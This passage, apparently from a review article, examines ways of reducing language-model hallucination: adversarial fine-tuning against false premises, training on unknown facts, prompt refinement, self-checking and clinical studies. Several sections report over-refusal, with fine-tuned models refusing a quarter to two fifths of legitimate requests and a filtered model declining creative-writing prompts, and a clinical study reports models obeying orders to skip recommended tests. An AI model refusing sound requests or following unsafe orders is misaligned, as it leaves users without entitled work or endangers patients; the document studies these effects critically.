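Chen and colleagues report similar results for the other three subjects. In their discussion, they give GPT-4o-mini's starting rate as 9% instead of 12%, but this difference is small compared with the rise to 100%. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the responses. Two people checked 50 of its grades and disagreed with one.

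The study did not include a model fine-tuned on 300 ordinary examples, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing requests on which the models failed and how much came from any practice at answering carefully. Most of it probably came from the chosen requests, because ordinary examples would contain few rejections, but a comparison using equal numbers of both kinds of example would settle the question.

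All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and some newer ones do better without special training. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that some models now dispute false information in users' questions. However, their responses often mix disagreement with affirmation or disagree indirectly, and reading them did little to correct or prevent misconceptions. Counting how often a model rejects false information can therefore overstate the benefit to users.

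### What did the models learn?

The fine-tuned models had learnt more than a list of 50 drugs, since they also rejected requests about singers and places. But the new requests were based on the same false premise as the original ones, that two names for one thing refer to two different things.

A model could get a perfect rejection score on such a test by rejecting any request that recommends one named thing over another. It could also give the right reason without checking, by always claiming that the two names refer to the same thing, since this was true of every pair in the test.

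Two further tests would help to separate a general habit of checking from a reaction to this one form:

- Requests with the same form but a sound premise, such as a letter about two drugs that really are different. A model that checks would write the letter.
- Requests with a false premise of another form, such as an invented dose, a drug that does not exist, or a question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Literature. A model that checks would dispute them.

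Chen and colleagues ran something close to the first kind of test, using 20 legitimate requests for persuasive messages, but did not report the second kind. Ten requests were about real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), five were about hypothetical event cancellations, and five were about real government announcements. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of the 20, and the fine-tuned Llama with 12.

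These refusals suggest that the models had partly learnt to react to the form of the request. The models also rejected some false requests without giving the right reason, which suggests the same thing. Such rejections made up 21% of GPT-4o-mini's responses about cancer drugs and 29% of Llama's. The 79% and 70% that gave the right reason fit either explanation. The results support the claim that training on one kind of false premise transfers to new subjects, but not the claim that it transfers to new kinds of false premise.

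### Refusing legitimate requests

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini refused 25% of the legitimate requests and Llama refused 40%, both more than before. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection, because the models still complied with most legitimate requests and gave reasonable explanations when they refused. This conclusion is hard to accept given the refusal rates, and because the models usually explained that the request might be unrealistic, although 15 of the 20 legitimate requests were based on real events.

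With only 20 requests, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 22% to 61% for Llama. The rates also apply only to requests that resemble the trap.

Even so, the fine-tuned model can wrongly refuse many requests when legitimate ones far outnumber false ones. Suppose a clinic asks GPT-4o-mini for 100 letters advising patients to change their medicine, and five of the requests mistake two names for the same drug for two different drugs. At the rates in the study, the original model would write four or five false letters. The fine-tuned model would write none, but it would refuse about 24 of the 95 legitimate letters. Fine-tuning could still be worthwhile, because a refusal may take up a few minutes of staff time while a false letter may harm a patient.

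Models trained to refuse harmful requests have the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how they also refuse harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. A genuine drug recall resembles the false letters in Chen's training set at least as closely as that question resembles a harmful request.

One possible remedy is to have the model consider the request before deciding. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a reflection step to the training examples. Across 15 models, this significantly reduced refusals of harmless requests compared with training without it, while the models remained safe. The study concerned harmful requests, so it is not direct evidence about false premises.

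General benchmarks are a poor check for over-refusal. Chen and colleagues ran ten, including medical licensing exams and tests of general knowledge, and the fine-tuned models scored almost as well as before. But most of these tests consist of exam questions, which are nothing like a request for a letter about a drug recall. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the refusals in training data to reduce false refusals, and scores on standard benchmarks barely moved. Stable scores therefore don't rule out a change in how often a model refuses.

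### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

The models in Chen's study already had the facts they needed, but this isn't always the case in adversarial training. Trainers look for questions that a model gets wrong, and the model won't know the answer to many of them. Training it on the correct answer to such a question teaches it a new fact.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on new knowledge affects the facts a model already has. They used Google's PaLM 2 and short questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. Before training, they asked the model each question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model answered correctly at least once, and as unknown otherwise.

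They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. They used the fall in accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. The model learnt the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell in roughly a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learnt / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learnt / all examples)

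If the model learns unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points.

The length of training therefore matters. Gekhman and colleagues compared stopping when the model scored best on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with training for 50 passes. The table shows accuracy on all test questions and on the best-known facts, for which the model's most likely answer was always right before this training.

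| Training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, early stop | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model always got right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Facts it sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got nearly half of its best-known facts wrong. Either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of this damage.

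The most useful examples were facts that the model sometimes got right. This suggests that adversarial trainers should look for questions a model answers unreliably, and be more careful with those it always gets wrong. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar filter for models that answer questions about pictures. An altered picture enters the training set only if the model answers correctly in three to seven of its attempts and fails in the rest.

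### Why do new facts damage old ones?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage to forgetting. The model stores related facts in overlapping patterns of numbers, so changing its weights to store a new fact can disturb an old one. Two remedies reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2. One freezes part of the model so that it learns fewer new facts. The other, self-distillation, trains the model to stay close to its earlier outputs while it learns. Freezing would suit adversarial training against false premises, which aims to change how the model responds, not to add facts.

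Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied which new facts do the most harm. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about some of these people, so they could control which facts it knew. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four kinds of fact.

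When every training example of one kind, such as field of study, was unknown to the model, accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learnt about. Accuracy on other kinds of question fell less. The damage grew slowly at first as the number of unknown facts rose, provided the training set kept some known facts of the same kind. Without them, even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage.

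Dang and colleagues traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost attention and reduced the errors.

They also found that the damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. This is a side effect of training on new facts, which differs from learning to reject a false premise. Still, it shows that what a model learns in fine-tuning can depend on a question's wording, which makes it more plausible that the models in Chen's study had learnt the form of the trap.

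### Training only on what the model knows

If training on facts the model doesn't know causes hallucination, trainers could remove those facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know*, using ordinary training conversations instead of adversarial examples. Their method splits each training response into separate claims, writes five questions about each claim, and asks the model each question twice before training it. A claim counts as known if the model's answers support it for at least two questions and contradict it for no more than two. Another model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

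They tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and asked it for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 4 requests and made 5,061 claims that the checkers could support, which were 36% of the total. After fine-tuning on the rewritten responses, it declined 252 requests and made 2,561 supported claims, or 56%. By these figures, unsupported claims fell by nearly four fifths, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by about half.

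Becker and colleagues also report that a combined score rose from 34 to 76, but this score counts every refusal as fully correct. They acknowledge that the increase reflects a more cautious model, not better answers to the same share of questions.

They then varied the share of known claims while keeping 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals in the training set. With only known claims, the model declined to write 214 biographies, and 52% of the claims it made had support. With half known and half unknown claims, it declined 13, and 40% of its claims had support. With only unknown claims, it declined 4, and 39% had support. The refusals apparently had a strong effect only when the other training examples stayed within the model's knowledge. If this also holds for adversarial training, adding "I don't know" examples will not achieve much while other examples teach the model to state facts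 it doesn't know.

The last two results are nearly equal, which does not fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and the responses in Becker's comparison also contained fewer claims when more of them were unknown.

To measure over-refusal, Becker and colleagues used three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. They report what share of the unanswerable questions the model refused and what share of its refusals were correct. The share of answerable questions it refused can be calculated from these two figures.

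| Test set | Unanswerable, refused: ordinary training | Unanswerable, refused: known claims only | Answerable, refused: ordinary training | Answerable, refused: known claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ (real questions with invented nouns) | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Over-refusal roughly doubled in every set. On the false-premise set, the method led the model to catch 7 more bad questions per hundred but also to refuse 11 more good ones, so it made the right choice slightly less often overall. On the other two sets, the gain was larger than the loss.

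The model also over-refused on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, not its factual knowledge. It refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing. Its lower score on the test was due entirely to these refusals.

### Attacking the model again

The 100% rejection rate in Chen's study applies to a fixed set of requests. Nobody searched for new wordings that would get past the fine-tuned model, though a determined user might, and an ordinary user might find one by accident. Lamba and colleagues credit adversarial training with reducing hallucinations on adversarial and noisy inputs, but the benefit could be much smaller on inputs found after training.

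Searches of recent preprints found no study that trained a model to hallucinate less in its written answers and then tested it with new attacks. Sharma and colleagues' search for harmful rewordings could serve as such a test, but they applied it only to models without this training. They found no general relation between a model's size and its resistance to the rewordings.

Research on related problems suggests that one round of adversarial training is not enough. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model produces hallucinations and another learns to detect them. After one round, training on the new hallucinations soon did little to improve the detector, and further rounds were needed to make them harder to detect. However, this training improved a detector rather than a model that answers questions. In *CHASE* (2026), which concerns harmful requests, each of three rounds of attack and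 retraining made the model more resistant, but the gains shrank each time.

Models will also need retraining when users run into failures that the trainers did not foresee. According to Euronews, Chen's team stressed that it is impossible to anticipate every built-in tendency that might lead a model to a flawed response. Fine-tuning the small Llama model took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented hardware, although OpenAI charged 1.5 times the normal price for using a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Most of the work is in finding the new failures, writing sound responses to them, and testing again for over-refusal and forgotten facts. An organisation that moves to a new model has to repeat these tests, because the fine-tuning changed only the weights of the old one.

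## How is a prompt refined to reduce hallucination?

A prompt is everything a model receives before it answers, including the user's request, any instructions from the operator, and any documents. Because prompt refinement changes only this text, people can use it on commercial models that they cannot retrain. A new prompt can draw out knowledge the model would not otherwise use, allow the model to abstain, or supply a source text to answer from.

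### What a prompt can and cannot change

Models store many facts that they fail to produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by removing the passage and asking four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail on the reverse question, which asks what famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

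GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate steps. Across the models tested, such steps recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. This leaves plenty of room for a better prompt to help, although the test of recall was strict, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly more often than not. The facts also came from a source that developers are likely to favour in training, and the share stored would be far lower for a company's internal records.

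Allowing a model to abstain can matter as much as recall. In Chen's experiment with drug names, this permission alone led GPT-4 to reject most of the false requests, although it added no new information.

Rewording a prompt can't supply a fact that neither the prompt nor the model contains, such as a stranger's birthday. The person writing the prompt can either add the birthday or make the model more likely to answer "I don't know."

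### Repairing the user's wording

*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes errors that arise because a prompt is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, even though the task is well defined. One remedy is to have a program rewrite the prompt before it reaches the main model.

Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *CPR*, call their version Curative Prompt Refinement. They fine-tuned small language models on damaged sentences paired with correct ones, on pairs of reworded questions, and on keywords paired with short descriptions. The small model cleans and rephrases the request, then writes descriptions that might help the main model to understand it. The program ranks these descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model:

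perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each piece of text)

If the model gives every piece a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The program keeps the descriptions with the lowest perplexity and adds them to the request.

In *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025) first use a small model to classify the errors in a request, which determines the repairs the request needs. The table shows their examples.

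| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punctuation and capitals | what is the caPital of fRAnce? | What is the capital of France? |
| 2. Spelling and grammar | GAM | GAN (a type of neural network) |
| 3. Meaning | Tell me about transformers | Can you explain how Transformer-based neural networks work? |
| 4. Added description | A request that mentions "ViT" | The same request, with a note that ViT is an image-recognition model |

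In the last step, the small model repeatedly checks whether its description is sufficient and concise. The program then ranks the descriptions by perplexity, as in the curative method, and adds none if the repaired request is already clear enough. The team tried six small models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Phi-3 (3.8 billion), Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion).

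Each repair is a guess about what the user meant. GAM is also the usual abbreviation for a generalised additive model, a statistical method, so changing it to GAN could spoil a sound question. Similarly, a question about transformers may be about the electrical device. The ranking can also favour false text, because perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is true. A popular misconception can have a very low perplexity, and adding it to the request would give the main model a false premise.

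### What an 85% win rate means

The abstract of the multi-stage paper reports that refined prompts had a win rate of over 85% against the original prompts. This means that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared the answers to the two prompts and picked the refined prompt's answer as better in over 85% of pairs. It does not mean that hallucinations fell by 85%, because the refined prompt's answer can win by being clearer or more relevant even if both answers contain the same false date.

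The paper also includes a more direct measure, the Hallucination Index, for which GPT-3.5-turbo scored each answer from 0 (entirely accurate) to 1 (entirely made up). The figures below are averages over the six small models and three levels of deliberate damage to the prompts.

| Test set | Index, no refinement | Index, refined | Fall in index | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formed search queries | 0.81 | 0.37 | 54% | 86% |
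| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 38% | 78% |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.76 | 0.44 | 42% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 0.67 | 0.41 | 39% | 83% |

The win rate is above 85% on only one of the four sets. The index fell by 38% to 54%, but the hallucination rate may not have fallen by the same amount, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers are entirely made up or that every answer is half wrong.

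Even these falls are doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another table, meant to show how much the deliberate damage harmed the answers, gives the search queries scores of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.48 for light, medium and heavy damage. After refinement, the averages were 0.27, 0.36 and 0.48. The table's caption doesn't make clear whether its scores were measured before or after refinement. If they were measured before, refinement did not lower them. The paper also gives the unrefined prompts win rates of 72% to 76% on three of the test sets, even though win rates are measured against those same prompts.

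A test that removed one component at a time started from an index of only 0.30. The full method lowered this to 0.14, compared with 0.20 without the added descriptions and 0.24 without the cleaning. This suggests that both parts help, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the starting index is so different from those above. Shim and colleagues also warn that the method may do worse in law and medicine because of their specialised vocabulary.

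A similar system, *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), produced much smaller gains on a simpler measure. GPT-5 labeled each answer as hallucinated or not, using reference material where it was available. On three test sets of 500 questions each, the share of answers without hallucination rose by 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 1.4 points (seven answers) on each set for an 8-billion-parameter one.

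POaaS has several safeguards against changing what the user meant. It leaves well-written requests alone. It rejects any rewrite that differs too much from the original, loses a name, number or quotation, or is more than 2.4 times as long. If every rewrite fails these checks, the main model receives the original request.

Repair helped most when the request was badly damaged. After the researchers deleted 15% of the words at random, the smaller model's accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 63.7% to 40.2%. POaaS raised it to 47.6%, recovering about a third of the loss. Missing words are harder to repair than misspelt ones because a program often cannot tell which word is missing.

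### Standing instructions

An operator can also write instructions that apply to every request. These often tell the model to use only the supplied source, to say when the source lacks the answer, or to watch for errors in the input. They may also state a penalty for wrong answers. The table shows two such instructions applied to the consultation about an ear infection, with their intended results rather than measured outputs.

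| Instruction | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Summarise this consultation. | The patient has never smoked. |
| Summarise this consultation. Use only the transcript, and write "not discussed" where it lacks information. | Smoking: not discussed. |
| Summarise this consultation. The transcript may contain errors. Flag any statement that seems medically wrong. | The doctor said that amoxicillin is not a penicillin. Please check: it is a penicillin. |

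The instruction to use only the transcript targets faithfulness errors, but on its own it could make the model more likely to repeat the amoxicillin error. The instruction to look for errors targets factuality errors, but it can also lead the model to dispute correct statements. An operator who wants to reduce both kinds of error can tell the model to report what the transcript says and put any doubts in a separate note. If the model corrects the transcript without saying so, a reader can't tell what the doctor said.

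A single instruction can have a large effect on a narrow task. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite 25 résumés. It detected 62 hallucinations, or about 2.5 per résumé, in the versions written without safeguards, and none in those written with an instruction to stay within the source.

However, they found that this result did not hold for other models or temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Even with the same model and temperature, they detected two to four hallucinations when they combined the instruction with further safeguards. The sample was also small. If 11% of rewritten résumés contained a hallucination, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 25.

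*Promptomatix* (2025), which describes a tool for writing prompts, recommends telling models to express uncertainty and cite specific sources. It claims that asking for sources forces a model to ground its answer in information that can be retrieved. But a model without documents or a search engine can invent the reference along with the claim. Asking the model to quote the exact passage from a supplied document is safer because a program can check whether the passage is there.

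### Asking the model to check its draft

Another kind of refinement uses several prompts in a row, so that the model writes a draft, looks for errors and revises it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced an influential early version with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
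2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a new list that keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

In the better versions of the method, the model cannot see its draft in step 3, because models tend to repeat false statements in their context. The separate questions can also be easier than the original one. Calderon's team found that models have trouble recalling facts in reverse. Naming people born in a given city is harder than naming a person's birthplace, just as going from a club to a band is harder than going from the band to the club.

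The researchers tested Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, on 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. The table shows the average number of names per answer.

| Method | Right names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Checks answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Checks answered without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Hiding the draft removed more of the wrong names. There were 77% fewer wrong names than in the draft alone, but also 36% fewer right ones, and nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong. Counting only false statements would not reveal the loss of right names. On 418 factual questions with several-part answers, however, checking raised the share of correct parts that the model found from 38% to 46%.

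Prompting a model to reason, rather than to check its answer, can increase hallucination. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for a different model, Llama 2, wrong names rose from 3.93 to 8.92 per answer.

Self-checking also depends on the model's knowledge. If the model has wrongly learned that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will give the same wrong answer in step 3 and keep him on the list. Joseph (2026) likewise says in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that without outside data, the method may confirm incorrect answers.

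*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses four prompts to make the model plan a check, carry it out, decide whether there is a hallucination, and revise the text if there is. In the paper's example, one text says that a flying accident in 1944 cut short the career of the pilot Gordon Gollob, and another says that he was injured in a car accident in 1943. The model plans to compare the details, finds that the year and the type of accident differ, and decides that the texts contradict each other. It then changes the accident in the second text to a flying accident in 1944. This removes the contradiction, but the procedure does not establish that the first text was right.

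Zhao and Zhang measured the results in two ways. The removal rate is the share of hallucinations that were gone after revision, as assessed by GPT-4o-mini. The success rate is the share of hallucinations for which the revision was acceptable. For most tasks, a revision was acceptable if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. GPT-3.5-turbo did the checking and revising.

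| Task | Removal rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| Dialogue | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Summaries | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| Contradictions | 87.3% | 79.3% |

In question answering, the method removed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations but produced an acceptable answer for only about one quarter. The gap is much smaller for summaries, perhaps because the source document contains the information needed to correct them. When a question comes without a source, the model can use only its own knowledge to correct its answer.

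The choice of model can matter more than the four prompts. When Zhao and Zhang simply asked DeepSeek-R1 to detect and revise hallucinations in question answering, it succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo with HalluClean. Adding background information to the prompt also helped, raising HalluClean's accuracy in detecting hallucinations in this task from 66.5% to 82.3%. Detection accuracy matters because a missed hallucination stays in the text and a false alarm sends a sound answer for rewriting.

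### Searching for a prompt automatically

A program can also write and test prompts itself. This resembles adversarial training, since the program looks for inputs on which the model fails, but it then changes the instructions instead of the weights. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, divide the available examples into training, validation and test sets and proceed as follows:

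1. A person writes a first prompt, and the program runs it on the training set.
2. The program collects the wrong answers and gives them to a language model along with the prompt.
3. The language model analyses the failures and proposes new versions of the prompt.
4. The program tries these on the validation set and keeps the best.
5. After up to three rounds, it measures the chosen prompt on the test set, which has played no part in the search.

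Suppose the first prompt is "Is this claim true or false?" and the model keeps answering "true" for claims that are only partly true. The search might produce the revised prompt "Answer 'true' only if every part of the claim is correct."

The search did not improve accuracy on average. Krazius and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on six sets of 200 questions, covering mathematics, logic, common sense and facts. The plain prompts averaged 74.5% accuracy, and the searched prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%. Adding solved examples to the prompt did better, with averages of up to 78.3%. The differences between the best method and the runner-up on each set were not statistically significant, but the researchers did not test the best method against the plain prompts.

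The POaaS study also tried three programs that search for better prompts, using the same small Llama model to propose the prompts and to answer them. All three lowered the share of hallucination-free answers on every test set, by 0.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They added thousands of tokens to each prompt, which probably overloaded such a small model.

The results also depend on how the program scores prompts. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), researchers searched for prompts that would help Llama 3.1 70B detect hallucinated code. When they scored prompts by the share of hallucinations caught, that share rose from 70.6% to 85.6%, but the results hardly changed when they scored prompts by exact matches with the expected answer. A search that rewards only correct answers may favour guessing, like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

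### Testing a refined prompt

Whichever kind of refinement people use, they need to compare the new prompt with the old one fairly.

The first step is to settle the test set, because anyone who chooses the questions after seeing the answers can make almost any prompt look good. The set should contain ordinary requests in roughly the proportions that users send them, along with difficult ones, such as requests with false premises and questions that the source does not answer. It also needs legitimate requests that look like the difficult ones, to reveal over-refusal.

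Each revision of the prompt should change only one thing, while the model, its temperature and the documents stay the same. If a new prompt adds "use only the source" and also asks for a second draft, and the results improve, the tester cannot tell which change helped. If the temperature is above zero, each request needs several runs because the answers will vary.

**Count errors by severity, and count what is missing.** Suppose two prompts each produce summaries of the same 200 consultations, with these invented results:

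| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error that could change treatment | 2 | 5 |
| Summaries with only minor errors | 24 | 9 |
| Summaries that omit an important fact | 6 | 14 |
| Requests declined | 0 | 4 |

Prompt B produces fewer summaries with errors than prompt A, 14 compared with 26, but its summaries contain more of the dangerous errors and omit more of the important facts. A clinic would probably prefer prompt A.

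**A difference between two prompts could be due to chance.** To check this, Krazius and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where one prompt succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the new prompt corrects 12 answers and spoils 5, for a net gain of 7. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 14% of the time, so the evidence for the new prompt is weak.

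The final test of a prompt should use cases that nobody consulted while writing or choosing it, because the best-scoring prompt may just have been lucky. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and every prompt has a true error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the luckiest prompt will typically make only about 5 errors, and its apparent advantage will disappear on new questions. As with fine-tuning, the test needs repeating when the model changes.

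## How much does a better prompt reduce hallucination?

In published experiments, better prompts have lowered hallucination rates by anywhere from very little to almost 90%, and some prompt changes meant as improvements have raised them. Nobody has a reliable average. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, includes only five empirical studies, and the publications differ too much in their models, settings and definitions for the reviewers to combine the figures. Many of the more detailed experiments come from medicine, where doctors can check each statement and judge what harm it could do.

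### A one-line warning about false details

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to false premises in patient cases. The researchers wrote 300 cases, each with one invented detail, and physicians checked them. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". If a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a high neurostatin level means, the researchers counted the response as a hallucination.

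The researchers tested six models with standard settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and with a temperature of zero. According to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the team's institution, the prompt added a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. Each model gave 300 answers per condition, for a total of 5,400.

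| | Standard prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| Mean of the other five (calculated) | about 69% | about 48% |

The warning cut the mean error rate by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half, though Eyal Klang, a senior author, told Mount Sinai that it cut the errors "nearly in half". Omar and colleagues report error rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods, and HealthDay repeats that range. It can't include the results with the warning, because GPT-4o's rate was then 23%.

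Lowering the temperature made no significant difference. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable continuation. If the most probable response interprets "serum neurostatin" as a real test, removing the randomness makes the model repeat the mistake more consistently.

Every case contained an invented detail, so these rates don't measure how often a doctor with an ordinary question would get a false answer. They also can't show whether the warning causes over-refusal. A model warned that its information may be inaccurate might treat a rare but real disease as possibly invented.

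As with Chen's fine-tuned models, even occasional over-refusal could cause many errors. If 100 of a hospital's 10,000 requests contain a false detail, the warning would prevent about 22 hallucinations at the study's mean rates, but if the model disputed 1% of the 9,900 sound requests, it would make 99 new errors. The hospital could check for over-refusal by running the same cases with a rare but real test in place of the invented one.

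### GPT-5 did worse without the warning and better with it

The same group later gave GPT-5 clinical cases with one invented detail each. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A mitigating prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a fall of 88%, whereas GPT-4o's rate had fallen by 57%.

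The warning therefore reversed the ranking of the two models. A hospital that compared them on plain prompts would choose GPT-4o, but GPT-5 would be the better choice if the hospital planned to add a warning to every request. Patients who use a chatbot are unlikely to add a warning themselves, so the hallucination rate without one matters more for them, unless the operator has put a warning in the system prompt.

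One possible explanation is that GPT-5 follows prompts more closely. A model that takes everything in the prompt as given will treat an invented test as real, but it will also act on a warning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in Chen's experiment with drug names. The explanation is only a guess, because neither experiment measured how closely the models follow instructions in general.

The comparison covers two models and one kind of false premise, and the GPT-5 results come from a paper released before peer review. It shows that a newer model can have a higher hallucination rate by default, but not that newer models usually do or that a warning will work as well on the next model.

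### Reminders in newer models

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study, from February 2026, that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could still repeat false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

Another Mount Sinai study, published in September 2026, tested reminders on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It was about unsafe instructions, not invented details. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of an instruction to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to save work, sometimes presented as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model had to choose one of four actions, which included obeying, keeping to the recommended tests, and asking a clinician for help.

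Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% with short reminders, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The researchers tested three reminders on 501 variants of 50 written scenarios and 100 cases adapted from hospital records, and ran every combination ten times.

The reminders removed 39% of the harmful choices, and the warning in the 2025 study removed a similar share of the hallucinations, 33%, so most of the errors remained in both cases. Obeying a dangerous order is not a hallucination, though, because a model can do it while knowing the relevant medicine.

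In about a fifth of the groups of ten runs, the model's answers fell into more than one category, and some of these groups contained both safe and harmful choices.

### Eighteen experiments on clinical notes

A standard prompt for summarising consultations already includes an instruction to stay within the transcript, so the remaining errors are rarer and harder to measure. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe 18 experiments that used GPT-4 at a temperature of zero with different prompts and workflows. Most experiments produced one note for each of the same 25 mock consultations between a patient and a family doctor.

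Fifty doctors checked the results, with two reading each note. They marked every sentence that the transcript did not support as a faithfulness error, and they also marked relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
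| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |

An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of the major errors.

The 1.47% is a share of sentences, and the notes averaged about 29 sentences each. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or about two for every five notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries, so Asgari's figure is at the bottom of that range.

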